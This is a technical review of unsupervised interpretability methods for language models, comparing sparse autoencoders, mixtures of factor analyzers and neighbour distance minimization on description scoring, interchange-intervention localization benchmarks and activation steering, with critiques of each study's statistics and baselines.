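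The best latents are easy to understand. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts used descriptions of SAE latents to predict whether each latent would activate on a given passage. Their averaged predictions were right for 27 of 30 passages. But the researchers drew these latents from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, and the SAE came from a model for medical search, so the result is weak evidence about typical latents.

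Repeating the comparison with only the highest-scoring descriptions would not necessarily solve the problem, because the scores can be misleading. In fuzzing, a common test, a language model reads text with some tokens marked and judges whether they fit the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied Neuronpedia's stored tests for 500 GPT-2 latents. In most of the texts that activated a latent, the token with the strongest activation was exactly in the centre. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the centre token was marked, without reading the description, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. With a more cautious reconstruction, the rule scored 0.880, which was not clearly better than the language models. The descriptions do contain some information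 about the latents. On ordinary text without this cue, one model's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 when it used the right descriptions, and at only 0.013 when it used shuffled ones.

A fairer comparison would use the same predictive test for both methods. Researchers have long evaluated SAEs this way. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, another model described 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, then predicted their activations on new text, and did significantly better on the latents. For an MFA, the model that describes the SAE latents could also describe each region, then decide which of two new contexts belongs to it. The wrong context should come from a neighbouring region, so that a vague description such as "text" or "fiction" would fail. Repeating the test with shuffled descriptions would show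 how much each method's score depends on the descriptions.

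## Testing the parts by intervention

A description can fit every text in a region even if the model doesn't use that region. Researchers can test whether it does by changing an activation while the model runs and seeing whether the output changes as expected. Shafran and colleagues did this in two ways. In localization, they looked for the part of an activation that carries a known variable, such as a city's continent. In steering, they moved activations towards a region and measured whether the model began to write about the region's theme.

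### Swapping a variable between two inputs

Localization relies on interchange interventions, which use two inputs, a base and a counterfactual:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual and store its activation at a chosen layer and token.
2. Run the model on the base. At the same layer, replace one part of the activation with the same part of the stored one and leave the rest alone.
3. Compare the model's answer with the answer it should give if only the variable of interest had changed.

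Suppose the base is "Paris is on the continent of" and the counterfactual is about Tokyo. If the swapped part encodes the continent, the model should now output "Asia". If the part encodes nothing else, the model should still output "French" after the same swap in a prompt about the language Parisians speak. The inserted values come from a real input, so unlike zeros or random noise, they occur in normal use. However, their combination with the rest of the base activation may never occur naturally.

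*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from such swaps. It scores each method by the share of pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer, leaving out pairs that include an input the model gets wrong without intervention. It reports each method's score at its best layer and its average score over layers. Shafran and colleagues used two of the benchmark's five localization tasks.

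RAVEL covers the continent, country and language of cities. Half of the base prompts ask about the attribute that the researchers swap, so the answer should change. The other half ask about a different attribute, so the answer should stay the same. A method that changes nothing would therefore score about 50%, as would one that replaces everything about the city.

MCQA is a set of multiple-choice questions whose answers are already in the prompt. For example, the prompt states that a box is brown, asks for its colour and lists four options. The hypothesis is that the model first works out the position of the correct option and then looks up the letter at that position, so the variable to swap is the position. Suppose the base prompt labels its options A to D and the fourth is correct, while the counterfactual prompt labels its options W to Z and the second is correct. If the swap transfers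 only the position, the model should answer B. If it answers X, the swap has transferred the letter. The task has only 260 questions, about 100 of them for training.

### Choosing which part to swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the part from pairs with known answers. It looks for a subspace, spanned by the rows of a matrix R, which are perpendicular unit vectors. With x for the base activation and x′ for the counterfactual one, the formula that *HyperDAS* (2025) gives for the new activation is

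x + Rᵀ(Rx′ − Rx)

The result equals x′ inside the subspace and x outside it. Gradient descent adjusts R to make the model give the predicted answer as often as possible.

Desiderata-based masking (DBM) selects from parts that already exist. A featurizer first turns both activations into lists of features, f and f′. DBM then learns a mask m that contains a 0 or a 1 for each feature, and the new list is

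(1 − m)f + mf′

The mask can cover the activation's ordinary coordinates, its principal components, or its SAE latents. For MFA, Shafran and colleagues first assigned the activation to its most likely region. The mask then covered that region's identity and the activation's latent coordinates within it.

All of these methods therefore need labelled pairs. PCA, SAEs and MFA count as unsupervised only because they construct their features without labels. Unlike DAS, MFA may also be unable to isolate a variable that lies diagonally between two axes within a region, because those axes are arbitrary and the mask can only keep or drop whole axes.

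### Localization results

The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each method's best layer. The first column gives results for swapping the entire activation, and the DBM column gives results for a mask over ordinary coordinates. The first column comes from Mueller and colleagues. The rest come from Shafran and colleagues, who did not include the full-activation baseline.

| Model and variable | Entire activation | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
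|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 62 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 56 | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 57 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, answer position | 77 | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 62 | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 57 | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
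| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 53 | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answer position | 68 | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

On RAVEL, MFA beats the SAEs by 4 to 14 points and PCA by 7 to 16. It also beats DBM on ordinary coordinates in five of six cases. On continents, it matches DAS, which learns its features directly from the answers. But for the country of a city in Gemma, MFA is only three points better than swapping the entire activation, while DAS is almost eleven points better.

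On the multiple-choice task, MFA beats the SAE by 15 points in Gemma, but most of that lead exists because the SAE does worse than swapping the entire activation. MFA beats this full swap by only about three points in either model. The full swap can work well here because, at some layers, the last token may already contain the position of the answer but not yet its letter. If each of the about 160 questions not used for training counted once, the 95% margin of error around 80% would be about six points, so the differences between MFA, PCA and the full swap are weak evidence that any one of them is better.

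Shafran and colleagues say they took the other methods' scores from the benchmark, but some differ by two or three points from the table Mueller and colleagues published. With the published values, MFA would score slightly below PCA on answer position in Gemma (80.2 to 81) and below DAS on continents in Llama (81.6 to 83).

On the multiple-choice task in Gemma, MFA and the SAE both average 51% across all 26 layers. The SAE averages higher through layer 16, at 48% to MFA's 42%. At layer 17, MFA jumps from 36% to 80%, and from that layer on it averages 67% to the SAE's 57%. PCA and DBM also jump at layer 17, so this is probably where the answer's position reaches the last token. MFA therefore does better in the layers where the variable is easiest to find, but its score of 80.2% is from layer 17, and it does not exceed 69% at any other layer.

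### Advantages of the small MFAs

For this test, Shafran and colleagues fitted new MFAs to the benchmark's own training prompts instead of using the large ones they had trained on The Pile. The new MFAs had 25 or 50 regions for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for the multiple-choice questions. The SAEs were the public ones, which have to describe every kind of text. An MFA trained only on prompts about cities can use all its regions to distinguish cities, whereas most latents of a general SAE have nothing to do with cities.

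The mask was also easier to learn for MFA. Once an activation is assigned to a region, the mask selects from that region's identity and at most 50 latent coordinates. For an SAE, it selects from tens of thousands of latents, which is a lot to learn from about 100 questions. The MFA results are also the best of four combinations of K and R for each task. If Shafran and colleagues picked the combination using the same validation data they report scores on, those scores are somewhat too high. Mueller and colleagues say they did not tune their baselines exhaustively.

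PCA is a better-matched baseline in this respect, because Mueller and colleagues apparently also computed its components from the benchmark's examples. They suspect that about 100 examples were too few to compute good components on the multiple-choice task. The same concern applies to MFA, whose 250 regions in Gemma, with 50 loadings each, have 29 million parameters in total. Some regions may therefore fit little more than individual prompts.

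The results at early layers are another reason for caution. In Gemma, MFA already scores 74.3% on continents at layer 0, more than the SAE reaches at any layer. That early in the model, the activation at a city's name can contain little beyond the name and the words just before it, so the regions may simply group the names in the training prompts. A test on cities absent from those prompts would show whether the regions represent continents more generally.

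Researchers could make the comparison with SAEs fairer by applying the mask to the large MFAs from The Pile or by training small SAEs on the benchmark's prompts. They could also use ARC Easy, another task in the benchmark, which has the same position variable but about 5,000 questions instead of 260.

### Whether these variables need local geometry

Shafran and colleagues ran two ablations to test which parts of the MFA matter. In the first, on Gemma, they let the mask select only centroids, not latent coordinates. The RAVEL scores hardly changed, at 86 for continent, 64 for language and 59 for country. Accuracy on answer position fell from 80% to 39%. They conclude that a city's attributes depend mainly on which region its activation is in, whereas the position of an answer depends on the offset within the region.

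The second ablation is the single factor analyzer described earlier, which matched the mixture on RAVEL but reached only about 35% on answer position. It has one centroid for all activations, so swapping the centroid changes nothing, and its success on RAVEL must come entirely from its 10 or 20 loadings. This complicates the conclusion from the first ablation, because either centroids alone or loadings without separate regions are sufficient on RAVEL.

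These findings are compatible if cities with the same attribute form clusters that differ along a few directions. A city's cluster and its position along those directions then contain the same information. In that case, the RAVEL results show that MFA finds useful structure, but not that the structure has to be local. They also mean that the mixture is not why MFA beats PCA on this task. The remaining possible reasons are the separate treatment of noise, the number of directions, and how the mask uses them.

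The multiple-choice task seems to be better evidence for locality, since the single factor analyzer fails there. However, that analyzer also had far fewer loadings in total than the mixture. More seriously, PCA scores 77.9% in Gemma and 74.3% in Llama, and DAS scores about 92% in both, although each method uses a single set of directions for the entire space. One global subspace is therefore enough to capture the position of the answer. The 25 or 50 loadings of the single factor analyzer may have captured larger sources of variation in the prompts, such as the object or its colour, instead of the position.

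The centroid ablation shows only that when an MFA divides these activations into 100 or 250 regions, the boundaries do not follow the position of the answer, so information about that position must be in the offsets. To test whether locality itself helps, one could use DAS to learn a separate subspace in each region and compare the result with a single subspace that has the same total number of directions.

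### Two ways to steer

Localization starts from a variable that the researchers already have in mind. Steering starts from a region that the MFA has found, which is closer to how people would use an unsupervised method. Shafran and colleagues define one intervention for centroids and another for loadings:

x → (1 − α)x + αμ

x → x + Wv

The first intervention, interpolation, moves the activation x a fraction α of the way towards the centroid μ, with α between 0 and 1. The second adds an offset along the loadings, where v contains the chosen latent coordinates. Centroids and loadings need different operations because a centroid is a location and a loading is a direction. For example, let x be (10, 0), μ be (6, 8) and α be 0.25. Interpolation gives (9, 2), which is a quarter of the way to the centroid. Adding a quarter of the centroid to x instead gives (11.5, 2), whose first coordinate is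 further from the centroid's than x's was. The drawback of interpolation is that it also removes a quarter of the original x.

Only the first intervention has benchmark scores. The evidence for offsets consists of lists of promoted tokens, such as those for the "National" region in the previous section.

Shafran and colleagues add that loadings often promote a subtopic of their region even when the activation lies outside that region. This is useful in practice but fits poorly with the idea of a local subspace. If a direction has the same effect everywhere, it behaves like a direction in an SAE's dictionary, and the region has only helped to find it.

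### How the benchmark scores steering

The scoring method comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). The steered model answers ten ordinary instructions for each concept, and a language model gives each response three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low, so a model can't score well just by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge". For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0.

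Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts, which they took from descriptions of SAE latents, on instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Simply asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, with an average score of 0.894. Two supervised steering methods also beat the SAEs, which scored 0.165:

- Difference-in-means takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and adds the resulting direction to the activation. It scored 0.239.
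- ReFT-r1 trains one direction per concept to detect the concept and steer towards it at the same time. It scored 0.543.

Shafran and colleagues adapted this test to models without instruction tuning. They steered each model as it continued "I think that", and they dropped the rating scale for following instructions. For each of 250 random centroids or latents per layer, they tried about 15 strengths and generated eight continuations of up to 50 tokens at each strength. GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations. Strengths ranged from 0.15 to 0.80 for interpolation. For the other methods, they added the direction with a multiplier between 0.4 and 100.

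Shafran and colleagues then reported the score at the best strength for each centroid or latent. This overstates the scores, because the best of 15 noisy averages is best partly by chance. Wu and colleagues avoided this by choosing the strength on half of the instructions and scoring it on the other half. The bias does not explain why MFA did better than the SAEs, because the SAEs had about twice as many averages to choose from. Some latents suppress their concept, so Shafran and colleagues tried every latent in both directions and kept the better result.

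### Steering results

Centroids steered better than SAE latents and difference-in-means in most settings. In Gemma, their median score was roughly twice that of the SAEs, and in Llama it was about a third higher. Layer 8 of Llama was the exception, even though the MFAs had a much lower reconstruction error there than the SAE, so better reconstruction does not guarantee better steering. Prompting and ReFT-r1 did better than all the unsupervised methods, as they had in AxBench.

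The advantage comes entirely from the concept ratings. Shafran and colleagues write in their introduction that MFA typically doubles both coherence and agreement with the concept, but their own fluency ratings contradict the first part. All three sizes of MFA were less fluent than the SAEs at every layer:

| Model and layer | Prompting | SAE | MFA (range over three sizes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 6 | 1.010 | 0.967 | 0.841–0.869 |
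| Gemma-2-2B, 18 | 1.010 | 1.004 | 0.847–0.897 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8 | 0.995 | 0.938 | 0.902–0.935 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 22 | 0.995 | 0.962 | 0.892–0.954 |

Prompting also scores only about 1 out of 2 for fluency, even though it does not alter any activations, which suggests that 1 is close to the practical maximum for these short continuations. Compared with prompting, centroid steering reduced fluency by 11–17% in Gemma and 4–10% in Llama. In Gemma, the MFAs' concept ratings were about as high as those of ReFT-r1 and prompting, so lower fluency may account for much of the remaining gap to the supervised methods.

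### Interpolation or addition

Centroids and latents received different interventions in the main test, so the difference in scores could be due to the intervention. Shafran and colleagues checked this at layer 18 of Gemma with a separate sample of 100 centroids from the largest MFA and 100 latents. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final score.

| Intervention | MFA centroids | SAE latents |
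|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 0.24 ± 0.20 | 0.177 ± 0.19 |
| Addition | 0.124 ± 0.14 | 0.195 ± 0.21 |

Centroids clearly work better with interpolation. With 100 centroids, each mean has a standard error of about 0.02 or less, and the difference of 0.116 is almost five times its standard error. For the latents, Shafran and colleagues write that interpolation sharply reduced performance, but the difference of 0.018 is smaller than its standard error. A paired comparison of the same latents under both interventions might still show a consistent difference.

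With the better intervention for each method, MFA's mean score is 0.24 and the SAEs' is 0.195, a 23% advantage. That is much smaller than the advantage in Gemma, where MFA's median was double the SAEs', and on this sample it could be due to chance. Means and medians can differ a lot here, since the standard deviations are as large as the means. A few latents that steer very well can raise the SAEs' mean while most latents do almost nothing. MFA's strength may therefore be that a typical centroid has some effect, which matters to someone who wants to use many of them. The difference may be small for a user who can search for the best latent.

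All four means are also low for a scale that goes up to 2. At a mean of 0.24, only one or two of eight continuations contain the concept, depending on whether one averages the ratings before or after taking the harmonic mean. Even at the best strength, the average centroid usually fails to change the topic.

The additive test probably didn't test centroids fairly. It used the same multipliers, from 0.4 to 100, for centroids and SAE directions, although an SAE direction normally has a length of 1 and a centroid is about as long as an activation. Unless the researchers rescaled the centroids first, any multiplier above 2 would overwhelm the original activation x. A centroid μ also includes the average of all activations, m, which x already contains, so adding the centroid counts this average twice. A better test would use x + α(μ − m), with smaller steps. This is close to difference-in-means,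 except that the MFA has found the group of texts without labels.

The reverse test would be just as useful. One could take the average activation on texts with a known concept and interpolate towards it, as one does towards a centroid. If this worked as well as the MFA, the interpolation rather than the regions would explain the MFA's success.

### Different targets for each method

The methods also had different target concepts. The judge rated MFA continuations against the descriptions of the regions, and SAE continuations against Neuronpedia's descriptions of the latents. A region about films is an easy target because almost any sentence about a film fits it, whereas a latent that responds to closing brackets in code is much harder to express after "I think that". Difference-in-means had the same disadvantage as the SAEs, because Shafran and colleagues trained it on concepts from the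 SAE descriptions, using 72 texts with each concept and 72 without.

The descriptions may also be wrong. A latent might reliably steer the model towards one topic and still score 0 because its description names another. A newer model wrote the descriptions of the regions, and descriptions by newer models fit SAE latents considerably better than Neuronpedia's do (see the previous section). Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor result to descriptions that tend to name single tokens rather than more abstract concepts.

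They tried to correct for this by using labelled texts to select the latent that best detected each concept. This raised the SAEs' average detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the best supervised methods, but their steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. This result agrees with the earlier finding that latents that recognize a concept in the input often have little effect on it in the output.

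A simple control would be to prompt the model with the descriptions from both methods. If prompts based on the regions' descriptions also score twice as high as those based on the latents', the regions are easier targets. Dividing each steering score by the matching prompting score would remove much of this difference.

### Later results for SAEs

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) shows how much the choice and labelling of latents can matter. Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics, such as "baseball". For each pair of latent and tag, they measured how well the latent's activity in a post predicted the tag. They then removed rare tags, as well as latents with little direct effect on the output, and kept the 50 best pairs per forum.

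They steered the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B with these latents at two layers and evaluated them on AxBench. They fixed the selected latent at a high value instead of adding its direction, and chose the strength for each latent by cross-validation. For several forums, the latents scored about as high as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small additions to a model's weights, but prompting still scored higher. In the original benchmark, LoRA scored about 0.6 on this model, and SAEs scored between 0.14 and 0.19.

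Better labels explain part of the improvement. Prompting also improved when it used the Stack Exchange tags, probably because "baseball" is a clearer prompt than a long automatic description. This supports the concern that scores for different sets of concepts are not comparable. Selecting the latents also helped, since the selected ones did better than random ones when both had Neuronpedia's labels. Removing the filter for direct effects on the output made only a modest difference.

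This result is compatible with the failed correction by Wu and colleagues, who had to find a latent for every concept on a fixed list, even if no good one existed. Jørgensen and Hansen could also choose the concepts, and kept only those with a matching latent. Their result shows that an SAE contains some latents that steer well, but not that a typical latent does. The comparison with LoRA is indirect because the LoRA scores come from the earlier study, which used different concepts.

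The judge is another source of error. Jørgensen and Hansen found several responses on the right topic that received a concept rating of 0. In a small trial, Danish bachelor students gave somewhat higher ratings than GPT-4o-mini on some scales, but there were no clear signs that GPT-4o-mini favoured one steering method over another. Random rating errors would add noise to the comparison between MFA and SAEs, whereas a judge that was stricter with narrow descriptions would favour MFA.

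The study did not include MFA, and it used a larger model with different prompts, so its scores cannot go into the same ranking. Its selection procedure would also work for regions. One could measure how well each region's responsibility predicts a tag, keep the 50 best pairs and steer towards those centroids. If both methods steered towards the same tags, neither would benefit from easier concepts or better descriptions.

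## Splitting the space by nearest-neighbour distance

An MFA gives each region of activation space its own local subspace. Neighbour distance minimization (NDM) also uses the distances between nearby activations, but it divides the whole space into a few perpendicular subspaces that all activations share. Huang and Hahn designed NDM in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) to find the variables that a model represents. One subspace might carry the current token, another the previous token and a third the topic. Every activation has a value in each subspace.

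### Why a correct split brings neighbours closer

Huang and Hahn argue that mutual exclusiveness matters more to superposition than sparsity, which Elhage and colleagues used to explain it. If the previous token is "the", it cannot also be "of", so the features for these two values never interfere. Features that often occur together, such as a token and a topic, do interfere unless their directions are perpendicular. A model should therefore pack the possible values of one variable into one subspace and give different variables perpendicular subspaces.

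If a model represents different variables in separate subspaces, activations that agree on a variable lie close together in that variable's subspace, however much they differ otherwise. In a subspace that mixes two variables, activations are close only if they agree on both, which happens less often.

Suppose an activation has four coordinates. The first two store variable A as either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the last two store an independent variable B in the same way. The table shows the four possible activations under two splits.

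| Activation | Correct split: coordinates 1, 2 and 3, 4 | Incorrect split: coordinates 1, 3 and 2, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0) and (1, 0) | (1, 1) and (0, 0) |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (0, 1) and (1, 0) |
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 1) and (0, 1) | (0, 0) and (1, 1) |

Under the correct split, every activation coincides with another in each subspace, so all the neighbour distances are 0. Under the incorrect split, the four activations are at the corners of a square with side 1 in each subspace, so the two nearest-neighbour distances add up to 2 for every activation.

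If each activation occurred twice in the data, exact copies would make the distances 0 under both splits. Exact copies are less of a problem for continuous variables. For example, suppose A and B are independent angles, each stored as a position on a circle of radius 1. Under the correct split, 1,000 random activations lie on a circle in each subspace, about 0.003 from their nearest neighbours on average. Under the incorrect split, they spread over a square, and the average distance is about 0.03. Ten times as much data would shrink the first distance by a factor of ten but the second only by about three, because a circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a filled square has 2.

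### The objective and the training procedure

NDM learns a matrix Q that rotates (and possibly reflects) every activation x. It then cuts the result, y = Qx, into S blocks of coordinates, each of which is one subspace. Training minimizes the average distance to the nearest neighbour, summed over the subspaces:

(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ ‖yₙ⁽ˢ⁾ − yₙ*⁽ˢ⁾‖, subject to QᵀQ = I

Here yₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is the part of activation n in subspace s, and yₙ* is the activation closest to it in that subspace. An activation usually has a different nearest neighbour in each subspace. The constraint keeps Q orthogonal, which preserves all distances in the full space. Without it, training could reduce the loss to zero by mapping every activation to the same point.

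Huang and Hahn also give an interpretation that does not depend on mutually exclusive features. The total correlation of the subspaces measures how much they depend on one another:

C = Σₛ H(y⁽ˢ⁾) − H(y)

H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Rotation does not change H(y), so lowering the entropies of the individual subspaces makes them more independent. Short neighbour distances indicate low entropy. The connection is only heuristic, because entropy estimates use the logarithm of the distance, whereas NDM minimizes the distance itself. NDM therefore gives more weight to subspaces where distances are large. Adding the logarithm did not help in preliminary experiments.

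NDM needs data that are not normally distributed, because rotating a round normal distribution doesn't change its neighbour distances. Independent component analysis, an older method that *ICA Lens* (2026) applies to language models, also looks for independent, non-normal parts, but each part is a single direction.

The loss cannot determine the number of subspaces or their sizes, so the procedure starts with many small subspaces and merges them:

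1. Set Q to the identity and divide the coordinates into equal blocks. For GPT-2 Small, which has 768 coordinates, the blocks had 32 each.
2. Take a batch of 128 activations and find each one's nearest neighbour in every subspace. The best run searched about 410,000 stored activations at each step.
3. Hold the choice of neighbours fixed and change Q slightly to reduce the distances to them. Repeat with new batches.
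4. After 20,000 steps, and then every 8,000, estimate the mutual information between each pair of subspaces, meaning how much one reveals about the other. Divide it by the pair's total number of dimensions.
5. Merge the pairs with values above a threshold, at most S/8 pairs at a time, and continue training. Stop when no pair exceeds the threshold or after 100,000 steps.

The threshold largely determines how many subspaces remain. With the other settings fixed, a threshold of 0.02 left nine subspaces at each of four layers in GPT-2, and a threshold of 0.05 left between 12 and 15. The reverse approach, splitting large subspaces into smaller ones, took longer and did no better in a preliminary test.

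### Results on toy models

To check the assumption about mutually exclusive features, Huang and Hahn trained small networks to compress 40 features into 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, with at most one feature per group active at a time. Each group was inactive on 25% of inputs. The trained network stored the groups in perpendicular subspaces, with features overlapping only within their own group.

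They then applied NDM to the activations of four such networks, without access to the features. For the network just described, it returned two six-dimensional subspaces, one per group. It also found the correct number and sizes of subspaces for a network with four groups in 12 dimensions. In that network, the two pairs of blocks that belonged together had normalized mutual information of 0.55 and 0.49, while every other pair was below 0.03. The results were close to correct but imperfect for the two larger networks, which had 160 features in 32 dimensions and 400 features in 64, because training sometimes got stuck with two groups mixed in one subspace.

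These tests show that NDM can find perpendicular subspaces where they exist, since all four networks had them. In a variant with only ten dimensions, the four groups didn't all fit, and the network superposed two of them. When each group was inactive on 75% of inputs, the groups overlapped slightly even though there was room to separate them. Many properties of real text are relevant even more rarely, so a language model is less likely to keep them perpendicular.

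### Tests against known circuits in GPT-2

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular task. Earlier researchers had worked out how two circuits in GPT-2 Small operate, including which information is present at which layer and token. One completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

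Huang and Hahn built five tests from these circuits, each for one variable: the previous token, the position of the repeated name (at two layers), the name itself, and the last two digits of the starting year. For each test, they swapped one subspace at a time between two prompts that differed in the variable, and measured the average change in the output over 1,000 prompts. If one subspace carries the variable, nearly all of the effect should come from swapping it.

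They measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. With Δₛ as the effect of swapping subspace s, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| / (2S Σᵢ Δᵢ)

It is 0 if all effects are equal and 1 − 1/S if one subspace has the entire effect. Huang and Hahn considered values above 0.6 satisfactory after looking at examples. A large subspace could score well because it contains most of the information, so they also divided each effect by the subspace's dimension or by its variance. The table shows the average of each version over the five tests.

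| Method | Raw effect | Per dimension | Per unit of variance | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| PCA (better of two orderings) | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Clusters of SAE latents | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| NDM | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The clusters are the strongest baseline. Huang and Hahn built them by grouping latents with similar directions and turning each group into a subspace perpendicular to the others. The clusters match NDM on raw effects and do better on two of the five tests, but NDM's subspaces carry the same information in fewer dimensions. In the year test, swapping one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a valid answer by 29.7 percentage points. The next most effective subspace had 128 dimensions and lowered it by 5.4.

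The score of 0.71 is the best of 24 combinations of settings, chosen on the same five tests. The average over all 24 is 0.63, and 22 of them beat the best SAE clusters, so picking the best settings does not explain the lead. The training text matters more. With the best settings, the score fell to 0.61 when the activations came from OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training data, instead of the more varied MiniPile.

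### What the subspaces contain

Huang and Hahn interpret a subspace by choosing an activation and finding others that point in nearly the same direction within that subspace. In a passage about working "under a different licence", the activation at "a" had clear neighbourhoods in four subspaces. In one, its neighbours were other occurrences of "a". In the other three, they were respectively tokens that followed "under", tokens at about the 118th position in their texts, and tokens in passages about licences and permission.

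Most subspaces kept the same role across inputs, but the split was coarse. Five of the 11 subspaces at this layer encoded slightly different information about the last few tokens, and together they took up 512 of the 768 dimensions. Another detected repeated tokens but encoded the current token when there was no repetition. Two had no clear interpretation, and neither did four of the 13 subspaces at a later layer. In one of the unclear subspaces, almost all activations pointed in the same direction. Their lengths there were usually between 10 and 50 but reached about 2,000 at end-of-text tokens. Massive activations may therefore have taken up this subspace.

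### Larger models

No circuits in Qwen2.5-1.5B or Gemma-2-2B were known in enough detail, so Huang and Hahn tested whether knowledge from the prompt and knowledge from training use different subspaces. Their prompts made a false statement, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and then asked which Nobel Prize Planck won. The model could copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from training. Replacing both mentions of Planck with an invented name removes the recalled answer, while replacing only the first makes copying harder.

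"Finding Features in Language Models from Local Geometry, Without Labels" tested each subspace by swapping it at all tokens between the original prompt and each altered version. Qwen normally copied the answer about 60% of the time. Swapping a 256-dimensional subspace with the version that had no real name raised copying to 100%, but swapping it with the other version had no effect on how often Qwen recalled the true answer. A 64-dimensional subspace mainly affected copying. Gemma also had subspaces that affected only one source, whereas the baseline splits typically affected both.

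This is good evidence that NDM finds something the models use, but it covers one type of prompt at one layer per model. Huang and Hahn again chose the best of several settings for each model, including a merging threshold of 0.02 for Qwen and 0.01 for Gemma. Without such a test, someone using NDM would not know which threshold to use.

One layer took about two hours on a single H100 GPU for GPT-2 Small and about eight hours for each larger model. For Gemma-2-2B, the matrix has 5.3 million entries, about a fifth of the number of parameters in the smallest of the large MFAs. Most of the computation goes into rotating the stored activations again at every step, which takes d² multiplications per activation. With the same number of neighbours to search, a step on Llama-3.1-8B would therefore need about three times as much computation as one on Gemma-2-2B.

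### The limit on perpendicular subspaces

The dimensions of perpendicular subspaces cannot add up to more than the dimension of the space. GPT-2 Small's space has 768 dimensions, so it has room for at most 24 subspaces if each has at least 32. The circle of weekdays needs only two dimensions, so NDM with these settings could not isolate it. Smaller starting blocks would help, and Huang and Hahn expect variables with few values, such as sentiment, to occupy very small subspaces. But even one-dimensional blocks would allow only 768 variables.

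NDM can handle superposition among the values of one variable, as in the toy network with 20 features in six dimensions, but it cannot separate variables that are superposed on each other. If two variables vary along directions 60 degrees apart, a subspace aligned with the first also picks up half of any change in the second, so swapping that subspace changes both. Dictionaries of overlapping subspaces remove this limit, but they require working out which subspaces are active on each input.

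It is still unclear how often models use perpendicular subspaces. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) predicts them for factors that are independent given the context. However, *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) describes existing models that represent independently changing variables in subspaces that are not perpendicular and contain overlapping information.

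Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, compared perpendicular and oblique subspaces, using labels to learn both. They trained small recurrent networks on several tasks and scored how much removing one subspace disrupted one task but not another. In networks with one type of neuron, the score rose from 0.37 to 0.47 when the subspaces were allowed to be oblique. In networks with another type, it fell slightly, from 0.73 to 0.70. These results cover one pair of tasks in networks far simpler than language models. No work from 2026 appears to extend NDM itself.

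### Comparison with SAEs and MFA

An SAE's dictionary does not connect related latents, which makes it awkward to change the value of a variable. To change the previous token from "John" to "Mary", researchers have to know which latent to turn off and which to turn on. Swapping an NDM subspace replaces the value in one step, even for names that have no latent. But the subspace comes without a list of its values, so researchers have to find them by looking up neighbours. A rotation loses no information, so NDM has no reconstruction error but also does not shorten the description.

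MFA and NDM differ most in how they treat combinations of variables. If ten independent variables each had 100 clusters of values, an MFA with a region for every combination would need 100¹⁰ regions. In practice, an MFA has to use the offsets to describe most of the variables. NDM needs only ten subspaces, and fitting an MFA with 100 regions inside each one would describe all the combinations with 1,000 regions. Huang and Hahn suggest something similar for SAEs. If only one latent could be active in each subspace, they expect the latents to converge to the centres of that subspace's clusters.

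This advantage disappears if the variables depend on each other. A city's country largely determines its continent, so Huang and Hahn did not use RAVEL to separate the attributes of cities, the task on which MFA did well. NDM might merge two such variables into one subspace. An MFA doesn't require independence, and its regions can group cities by continent even if country gives the same information in finer detail. No published test appears to compare the two methods on the same task, and their existing scores measure different things.

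## Recovering curved features from sparse autoencoder latents

MFA and NDM both learn new parts from a model's activations, but many models already have public SAEs. An SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry in some form. If several latents together cover a curved feature, such as the circle of weekdays, researchers could look for that group instead of training another featurizer. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues work out what such groups look like and propose a way to find them. They call the curved shapes concept manifolds.

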